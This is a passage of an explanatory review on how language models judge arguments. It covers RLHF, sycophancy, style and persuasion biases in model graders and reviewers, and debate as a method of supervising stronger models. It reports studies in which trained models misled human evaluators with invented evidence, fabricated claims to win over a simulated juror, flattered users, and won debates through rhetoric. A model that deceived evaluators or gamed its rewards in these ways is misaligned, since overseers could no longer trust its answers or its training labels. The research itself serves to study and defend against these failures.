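# Training language models to weigh arguments by evidence and logic rather than rhetoric

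## What it means to judge an argument on its merits

People use language models to grade answers, review research and give advice. These jobs require the model to judge how well the reasons given for a conclusion, called premises, support it. The merits of an argument are how true and relevant its premises are, how well they support the conclusion, and whether the argument meets the known objections. Rhetoric is the wording, tone, length, arrangement and claimed authority that can persuade without adding support. People and models can respond to either, and researchers have tried several ways of training models to respond to the merits.

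Here are two invented letters to a town council, both in favour of replacing a crossroads with a roundabout. The plain one reads: "The crossroads had 14 injury crashes in three years, 11 of them between a turning car and an oncoming one. The county put roundabouts at six similar crossroads, and injury crashes there fell by half. A roundabout costs more than new signals, but the signals we installed in 2019 changed nothing." The eloquent one reads: "Every parent in this town knows the held breath at that corner. We are a people who look after our own, and no serious person can still doubt where our duty lies. Let us find the courage to build."

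After reading the plain letter, a good judge should be somewhat more in favour of the roundabout. How much more depends on whether the figures are real and whether the county picked its six crossroads after an unusually bad year, in which case crashes would probably have fallen anyway. The eloquent letter should not change the judge's view, because it gives no reason to build a roundabout, and a bad argument for one is not a reason against it. Since both letters reach the same conclusion, a judge swayed by eloquence would do no visible harm here, and the fault would show only when the better writer argued for the wrong conclusion.

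### Three dimensions of quality

Most current research on argument quality starts from the taxonomy in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which is based on a survey of older theories. It divides overall quality into three main dimensions: logical, rhetorical and dialectical (concerned with the exchange between the two sides). These contain eleven narrower dimensions, for a total of fifteen including overall quality. The table describes the eleven in everyday terms, based on the simplified definitions in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024).

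| Dimension | Part | What a rater asks |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | Local acceptability | Could each reason be true? |
| | Local relevance | Does each reason bear on the conclusion? |
| | Local sufficiency | Are the reasons together enough to draw it? |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Credibility | Does the author seem knowledgeable and trustworthy? |
| | Emotional appeal | Do the reasons stir feelings that make people willing to agree? |
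| | Clarity | Is the language clear, correct and to the point? |
| | Appropriateness | Does the style suit the importance of the topic? |
| | Arrangement | Is the order easy to follow? |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Global acceptability | Is the argument as a whole believable? |
| | Global relevance | Does it help to resolve the dispute? |
| | Global sufficiency | Does it deal with the likely counter-arguments? |

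The plain letter scores well on the logical rows and gets some credit on the last row because it discusses cost. The eloquent letter scores on emotional appeal and arrangement, but on almost nothing else.

The taxonomy does not match the merits exactly. Its logical criteria come from informal logic, the study of everyday argument, where strict proof is rarely available. Johnson and Blair introduced them in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. *Socratrees* (2018), a study of argument software for lay users, describes their acceptability criterion as starting from premises the audience is willing to accept. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, that the premises must be rationally worthy of belief. Only the stricter standard is suitable for judging merits, because an audience may be willing to accept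 a falsehood. Thirty years after introducing the criteria, Blair kept them in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, but in much modified roles.

The overall quality rating needs even more care. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), it reflects each rater's own weighting of the other fourteen dimensions, including the rhetorical ones. A model trained to predict overall quality therefore learns, in part, to predict how rhetorically effective an argument is.

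Raters also often disagree. In the 2017 corpus of 320 arguments, three experts scored every dimension, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), which collected ratings of more than 5,000 online arguments, describes an apparently ironic one that defends censorship because the government allows no other view. Three trained linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on choosing the better of two arguments, and the best model agreed only moderately with human choices (0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale). However, only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how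 well a second person would have agreed with the first.

### Data, definitions and coherence

Judging an argument on its merits can mean at least three different things. One is comparing its premises with data. For example, the claim that a county's crashes fell by half can be checked against the county's crash reports.

Checking an argument against definitions requires no new observations. For example, someone might argue that because unemployment is 5%, 95% of adults have jobs. The 5% figure may be accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the official unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work. It leaves out retired people and most full-time students.

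Judging an argument's logical coherence means checking whether each step follows from the previous ones, regardless of whether the premises are true. The argument "Every approved drug has passed a trial; this drug has passed a trial; so this drug is approved" fails this test even if both premises are true, because a drug can pass a trial without being approved.

A good argument must be coherent, but coherence alone doesn't establish its conclusion, because valid reasoning can start from a false premise. "All metals sink in water; lithium is a metal; so lithium sinks in water" is logically valid, but the first premise is false, and lithium floats. A judge that rewarded only consistency would give this argument full marks.

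### How training can come to reward persuasion

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token, a word or part of one, at each point in a huge collection of text. When it predicts wrongly, they slightly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The text contains many careful arguments and many empty ones, but the training objective doesn't distinguish between them, because predicting a bad argument accurately scores just as well as predicting a good one.

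Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an ideal response written by a person or another model, and the model learns to produce similar responses. A developer could train a model to judge arguments by supplying arguments paired with ratings of their merit. The model would learn the raters' standards, so if they favored polished writing, it would learn to rate polished writing highly.

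Reinforcement learning doesn't require an ideal response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ratings are based on human judgments. Because people are slow, developers usually collect a batch of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Developers then train the language model against those scores, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

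Nothing in this procedure measures truth directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this affects sycophancy, which is agreement with the user regardless of the merits. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, that 70% correct it, and that the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher. Endorsements then rise to 54% of answers when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. The same identity holds for any measurable feature of a response, so training could increase eloquence in the same way. Under weak optimisation, a feature becomes more common if responses that have it score higher on average,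 even if raters don't prefer it every time.

Reward models often score answers that endorse a user's error above answers that correct it. For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers of each kind, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the top-scoring one, a simple form of optimisation, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and fell on the rest.

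*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of reward hacking with human evaluators. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how an automatic stand-in for that person scores it. Training raises the stand-in's score. Where that score departs from correctness, the model can raise it by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better, which is reward hacking. Because the stand-in copies human weaknesses, the same tricks may work on people.

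Wen and colleagues tested this by giving evaluators three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story and ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one story setting, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, it argued for wrong answers with consistent logic and more convincing invented evidence.

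The story result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only score how an argument sounded. Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, since human judges in earlier work could not read the whole text either; the critics answered that those judges had other aids. Chandna and colleagues then reran one story setting with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the hacking still did not return, so the original effect was fragile in more than one way. They did not repeat the human study or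 retrain the programming model. The 2024 figures remain a fair record of how one model's outputs fooled people, but they are weak evidence that a sound RLHF pipeline would produce such a model.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, but it published no experiment isolating the cause.

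Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to prosecute historical cases from London's Old Bailey before a simulated juror, with a reward based almost entirely on how far the juror's belief shifted. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but nothing in the reward favoured them over fabrication. Extra training in spotting fabrications made the models nearly perfect at it but barely changed their own conduct. The same model served as both juror and auditor, so the exact counts call for some caution. Directly penalising the bad strategies cut their use by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive.

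### What rhetoric is worth

Some rhetorical qualities, such as clarity, help a judge assess an argument, because a judge must understand a premise to check it. Wen and colleagues' study illustrates how a lack of clarity can hide faults. After training, the faulty programs were more tangled, and evaluators fell back on a few quick tests, which the programs passed.

A speaker's record is also evidence. Nobody can verify everything, and *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a textbook chapter, holds that when accepting a claim depends on trust, it is not a fallacy to consider personal characteristics that bear on trustworthiness. For example, a road engineer's opinion on roundabouts should count for more than a stranger's.

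A good judge should weigh signals such as endorsements, credentials and tone by how strongly they indicate the truth, rather than ignore them. Bayes' rule shows how to do this. If reviewers with a good record endorse 80% of the true findings in their field and 20% of the false ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a finding is true by four. A confident tone that accompanies true and false claims equally often should leave the odds unchanged. Informal logic uses critical questions for a similar purpose. For an appeal to expert opinion, *Socratrees* gives the example of asking whether other experts in the field agree. A signal also adds less once the judge has checked the facts it stood for, so someone who has read the crash reports learns little more from an engineer's title.

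These multipliers can shrink under training. Precise figures are usually evidence for a claim because they take some effort to obtain. But a model rewarded for sounding well informed can produce them without that effort, on either side of a question, and then they are very weak evidence for the judge. How strongly wording and style influence current models is an empirical question.

Questions of value are harder. Crash reports can't show how many injuries a year would justify the price of a roundabout. Romberg and colleagues hold that assessments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective and can have several valid answers. They want datasets to keep each rater's judgement instead of an average, but only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed do. Measuring persuasiveness instead doesn't solve the problem, because it depends heavily on the audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age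 of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which traits of the audience often mattered more than the language.

Most disputes about values include much that a judge can check, such as factual premises, shifting definitions, contradictions and unanswered objections. The judge can rate those parts and report the rest as a disagreement about values, rather than favor the better speaker. If the judge must pick a winner and the sides do equally well on everything it can check, the label will mostly reflect whose values the judge shares.

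## How far wording and style sway models that judge

To test whether wording sways a judge, researchers usually reword an answer without changing its content and have the judge rate it again. A style-invariant judge gives the same rating both times. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this test in a framework called CALM. A language model alters one of two answers, for example by padding it or adding an invented book citation, and CALM counts how often the judge's choice stays the same.

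CALM covers twelve biases, including some that concern the text itself, such as its length or emotional tone, and some that concern what surrounds it, such as which answer comes first or a note that 90% of people prefer one of them. The six models tested did well overall but still showed significant biases on some tasks. An earlier catalogue, CoBBLEr, found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, according to the summary in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

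Later models are biased judges too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tested twelve types of bias and found severe ones in most judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a strong reward model, which could pass its biases on to models trained with it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), style bias before any correction varied more than sevenfold across judges, from 0.10 to 0.76.

These tests measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. A judge that always chose the first answer would pass every test that kept the order fixed.

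### Appeals added to wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language sways models that grade mathematics. They chose mathematics because persuasion cannot make a wrong solution right. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked the results. Fourteen models then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a short appeal to the grader that left the mathematics unchanged. The seven kinds of appeal were based on Aristotle's division of persuasion into logic, emotion and character.

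Every judge gave inflated scores in some conditions. Among the four judges reported in detail, the largest rise from a single appeal was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. The strongest kind of appeal raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average rise in those 22 was 3.55%, so the average effect across all 24 was a little smaller. Two appeals together raised one judge's scores by as much as 10.6%. When that judge compared two solutions, adding an appeal to one of them raised its win rate from 36% to as much as 42%.

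GPT-4o resisted appeals better than most models, and one kind lowered the scores it gave on all six benchmarks, by up to 6.5%. Hwang and colleagues consider penalising manipulation an ideal response, but a grader who deducts marks for an irrelevant sentence is still letting that sentence affect the mark, and would presumably also mark down a correct solution that contained one.

Hwang and colleagues tried two simple remedies, on only one model and one benchmark, and neither solved the problem. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but left others about as strong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make matters worse, because the judge included the appeals in its justification. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed by appeals more often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

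The experiment compared solutions that had an appeal with solutions that had nothing added, so some of the change may come from the extra text. Comparing the appeal with a neutral sentence of the same length would have shown whether it did.

The scores before any persuasion are more striking than the inflation it caused. GPT-3.5 gave these wrong solutions an average of about 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. Partial credit may explain some of these high scores, since many solutions contained sound steps. The persuasive appeals added at most about a third of a point.

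### Confident research papers

Two experiments from 2026 tested much newer models on whole research papers. In both, one model rewrote submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference, and other models reviewed them.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 conference submissions, half accepted and half rejected. They made a confident version of each paper, with more words like "clearly", and a cautious version, with more hedges like "appears". Another pair of versions resembled the English of native and non-native speakers, without any grammatical errors. Six reviewing models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently favoured confident wording. Native or non-native style mattered much less, and its effect varied between models.

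The cautious versions were further from normal writing than the confident ones. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The reviewers may therefore have been penalizing heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. Hedges also change meaning, since "the drug works" and "the drug appears to work" are different claims. On an automatic check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds, though this rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedging and boosting words. Heavy hedging may be a fair sign of weak results in ordinary papers, but it wasn't one here, because the results were the same.

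In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which features of wording affect AI reviewers' ratings. They rewrote 120 papers of widely varying quality, each in two opposite directions along six dimensions. Two models rewrote the papers and five reviewed them. The table gives the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

| Feature of the writing | More of it | Less of it |
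|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertive claims, especially of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad framing of what the findings cover | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the paper's contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The ratings changed with how strong the work sounded, but sophisticated English made almost no difference. Switching between more and less emphasis on the evidence changed the probability of a "weak accept" by 13 percentage points on average, which could determine whether a borderline paper is accepted.

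Some of that effect may be deserved, because the rewriting models could reorganise text and change captions and tables, which may have made real results easier to find. Rewriting in either direction also tended to raise low scores and lower high ones. Chance alone would produce some of this, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually score higher the second time.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) supports the finding about vocabulary with a different kind of grader, a model-based system that scores written answers to questions. Answers in short, simple words and sentences generally scored about as well as more elaborate ones, and spelling mistakes had a noticeable effect only when more than 30% of characters were wrong. Repeating text generally lowered the score. Models that judge can therefore ignore some surface features well, at least when they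 are checking the content of an answer.

### Legal arguments: content and form

In a legal argument, the reasons and the eloquence are in the same sentences, so they are harder to separate than a mathematical solution and an irrelevant appeal. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them using 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases.

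Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if the arguments had made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 91% of the time.

These figures are not error rates, because the cases have no agreed right answer and a judge ought to respond to a better argument. The stronger advocates may have won through better points or better presentation. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they lacked good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

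Suttle and Lillis also had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, giving the summary to only one of the two. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, taking 51 to 68% of cases. If the summary made no difference, this would happen about once in 256 tries. Legal content therefore affects who wins, but they could not say how much it matters relative to form. The differences that legal content doesn't explain are not all due to rhetoric, because one advocate can reason better than another about the same point.

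Human experts didn't provide a clear standard either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate did, so the models were probably responding to something the graduates considered unimportant.

When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides' arguments, which has no legal significance, models often reversed their verdicts. The reversal rate ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning.

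GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning also scored as the least persuadable judge on the main measure, because it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones and so skilled advocates gained little advantage. A further test showed that it was easily swayed. Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide the case without seeing any arguments, then showed it one argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano changed its answer about 80% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 10%.

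Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument. It changed its decision 55% of the time when the conversation also included that earlier decision and the same argument came as the user's reply. The difference looks like sycophancy, though a judge hearing two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

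### What people find persuasive

Human preferences often supply the labels for training, so it matters whether people prefer the debaters who argue best. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates about government intervention in Britain. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), each in three configurations (alone, as a team of agents, and as a team with access to a database of arguments). Crowdworkers then compared pairs of short excerpts and made 9,702 judgements of which speaker was more persuasive. All nine model configurations ranked above all 13 students.

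Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters by the formal rules of the debates, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first. The crowdworkers' two favourites, GPT-4o and Grok 3 with teams and databases, fell to 13th and 14th. The student whom the crowdworkers had put last came tenth.

The contrast is smaller across the whole table. Six of the nine configurations fell, but the other three rose. The models still did better than the students overall, with an average place of 8th in the second ranking against roughly 14th.

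It is also doubtful that the second ranking measures logic. Each debater decided for itself whether it had lost, so a debater that never conceded could get a draw even with poor arguments. The study has no significance tests and covers a single topic. It gives some reason to think that people's preferences are a poor guide to which debater can defend a position, but only weak evidence that the models argued illogically.

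### Signals that models ignore

A judge can also fail by ignoring features that bear on reliability. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two conflicting passages from real web pages, and recorded which passage the model's answer followed. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, has since become a common source of conflicting evidence.

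The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, relied heavily on how closely a passage matched the question. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little effect or a slightly negative one. Wan and colleagues compared each edit with a harmless one, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. The mathematics experiment lacked this sort of control.

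CALM counts a judge as biased if an invented citation changes its choice, while Wan and colleagues treat indifference to references as a departure from human judgement. Both can be right, because a citation is evidence only if it is genuine and the study supports the claim. A good judge therefore has to check. The models in Wan and colleagues' experiment could not, because they saw only a short extract, without the web address or date, and were told to use nothing else.

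Those models are now old. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested source reliability more directly, though only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They gave the models evidence containing the correct answer to a science question and attributed it either to a respected authority or to an anonymous post. They also varied how recent and detailed the evidence was, and whether it came from an experiment. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, and the difference was statistically significant, but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers did not rise. Because both versions contained the right answer, the experiment can't test the most important case, in which a poor source makes a false claim that the model should reject.

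Kim and colleagues also replaced the supporting evidence with statements that conflicted with it. Accuracy fell significantly, but confidence did not, except for GPT-4o's stated confidence (p = 0.003). On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 67% with no evidence to 57% with conflicting evidence, while its stated confidence barely moved, from 85% to 83%. On school mathematics problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% as its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. So although there was no overall effect on confidence, it sometimes rose sharply when it should have fallen.

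Newer models still make confident claims when their sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions from ConflictingQA, with the conflicting passages, to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. They split each answer into separate claims and checked every claim against every passage. About half the claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Prompts asking for a balanced answer made little difference, and the strongest of them made Qwen3 slightly worse.

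This measure counts passages without weighing them. On average, only 14 to 19% of the passages that took a side contradicted a given claim. A model that had read them all and rightly dismissed a bad one would get the same score as a model that hadn't noticed the disagreement.

### Three causes with different remedies

A judge that approves a bad argument may lack the knowledge to find the flaw. GPT-3.5 is a likely example. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it solved only 8% of the school mathematics problems when it had no worked explanation to rely on. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, the same version of GPT-3.5 gave wrong solutions to problems from the same benchmark an average of 4.4 out of 5. A judge like this needs a reference answer or a way to check the calculation, or it needs to be replaced with a more capable model. Training it on expert ratings could do harm, because if it can't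 detect the errors the experts found, it may learn to predict their ratings from style.

Other judges may be able to tell good from bad but score everything too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whether passages answered a search query. The models consistently gave high scores, often with high confidence, to passages that did not. If a judge adds one point to everything, its ranking is still correct and a higher pass mark fixes the problem. Testing for this requires good items as well as bad ones, so Hwang and colleagues' set of wrong solutions can't show how much of the graders' over-scoring was of this kind. A judge can also have more than one fault, as the scores in Yu and colleagues' tests were also highly sensitive to a passage's length and surface wording.

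A learned preference for a style changes the ranking. If a judge adds one point for confident writing, a confident paper that deserves a 5 will beat a cautious one that deserves a 5.5, and changing the pass mark will not correct the order. When Li and colleagues repeated their reviews with a stricter prompt, ratings fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. Correcting such a preference probably requires training examples in which the confident argument is right no more often than the cautious one.

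## Whether the verdicts of debates follow the evidence

In AI research, a debate is an exchange in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's verdicts can serve as training labels. A model trained on them will learn whatever wins debates, so the method depends on whether hearing both sides helps judges reach the right answer.

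Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. They generally assign the consultant to argue for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

### People who hear both sides

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and bioprinted organs. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5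 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. People chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after the debate.

The five human experiments produced 507 decisions, but the main comparison uses 172 of them. Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68), even though accuracy rose only after debate.

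With only 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and a group that starts below 50% will drift up towards it if its members switch at random. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence. Of the 54 people who began with the false statement, 19 (35%) switched to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the true statement (11%) switched away from it. In consultancy, 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it.

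Two more groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Discussion made people more confident, but accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, and neither rise was statistically significant. Combining separate verdicts looked more useful. When Carro and colleagues put judges into groups of three after they had given their verdicts, and weighted each vote by confidence, group accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 gave 75% accuracy but discarded nearly three quarters of them, which might be acceptable to someone collecting labels.

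The experiment may have made the truth easier to see by requiring each debater to stay consistent with a general stance on the topic. The debater defending the false statement about American policy therefore also had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and the opponent could point to Concorde. Many real disputes contain no fact as decisive as that. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

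An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result on a more familiar topic, COVID-19. In it, 68 people judged claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultancy sessions show why one-sided advice is a poor source of labels. Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, but consultants arguing for a falsehood also persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right.

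### Why model judges gain less

Models are cheaper judges than people, and a developer who needed millions of verdicts would have to use them. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The table shows how six of them judged when given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
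| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma, a very small model, got significantly worse. The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be chance, and consultancy lowered its accuracy by about as much. Every judge in the table except Gemma finished far more accurate than the people did, although the paper's title contrasts humans who correct themselves with models that don't. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate could do little to raise their accuracy but could still lower it.

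To leave more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

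Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a more general explanation, based on programming problems and logic puzzles with checkable answers. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model labels it right or wrong. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer simply defends its solution. They scored the labels on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairings of models and had no effect for the other two.

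In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. These results suggest that a pairing succeeds when both conditions hold, but five pairings are too few to establish this, especially since the two conditions were always met or missed together.

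Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers they rejected about the same. Endorsing wrong answers is the more important error to reduce for training, because a model learns to repeat wrong answers that are labeled as right. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

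### Checking only some of the claims

Letting a judge check a few claims can make its verdicts worse, according to an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026. The experimenter used a model to invent three continents, each with a page of history and politics, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 read the page and debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong one. The judge never saw the page, but it could send a limited number of factual claims from the debate to an oracle. The oracle, another copy of the model, checked each claim against the page and replied that the text supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

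A 70-billion-parameter judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates when it was allowed no questions. The rate was 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. An 8-billion-parameter judge's rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two. The larger judge made no mistakes when allowed 20 questions, but the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates and not with the smaller judge.

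The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without the oracle but wrong with it, and found two main causes of these errors. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge picked a true claim by the dishonest debater that had little to do with the question, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. The judge was confusing the truth of a premise with its relevance. A debater could exploit this mistake by filling a bad argument with accurate details.

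The larger judge's failures came mostly from the oracle. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the oracle answered no, which made an essentially honest claim look false. A better oracle would remove many of these errors, so they are weaker evidence about debate itself. The study is also small, with three debates on each question and no significance tests. The larger judge's results are still a useful warning, because it was almost always right when it relied on the arguments alone.

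### Rhetoric for the true side and for the false side

Unlike these experiments, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) varied the debaters' rhetoric on purpose, using four detective stories whose culprits are known. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

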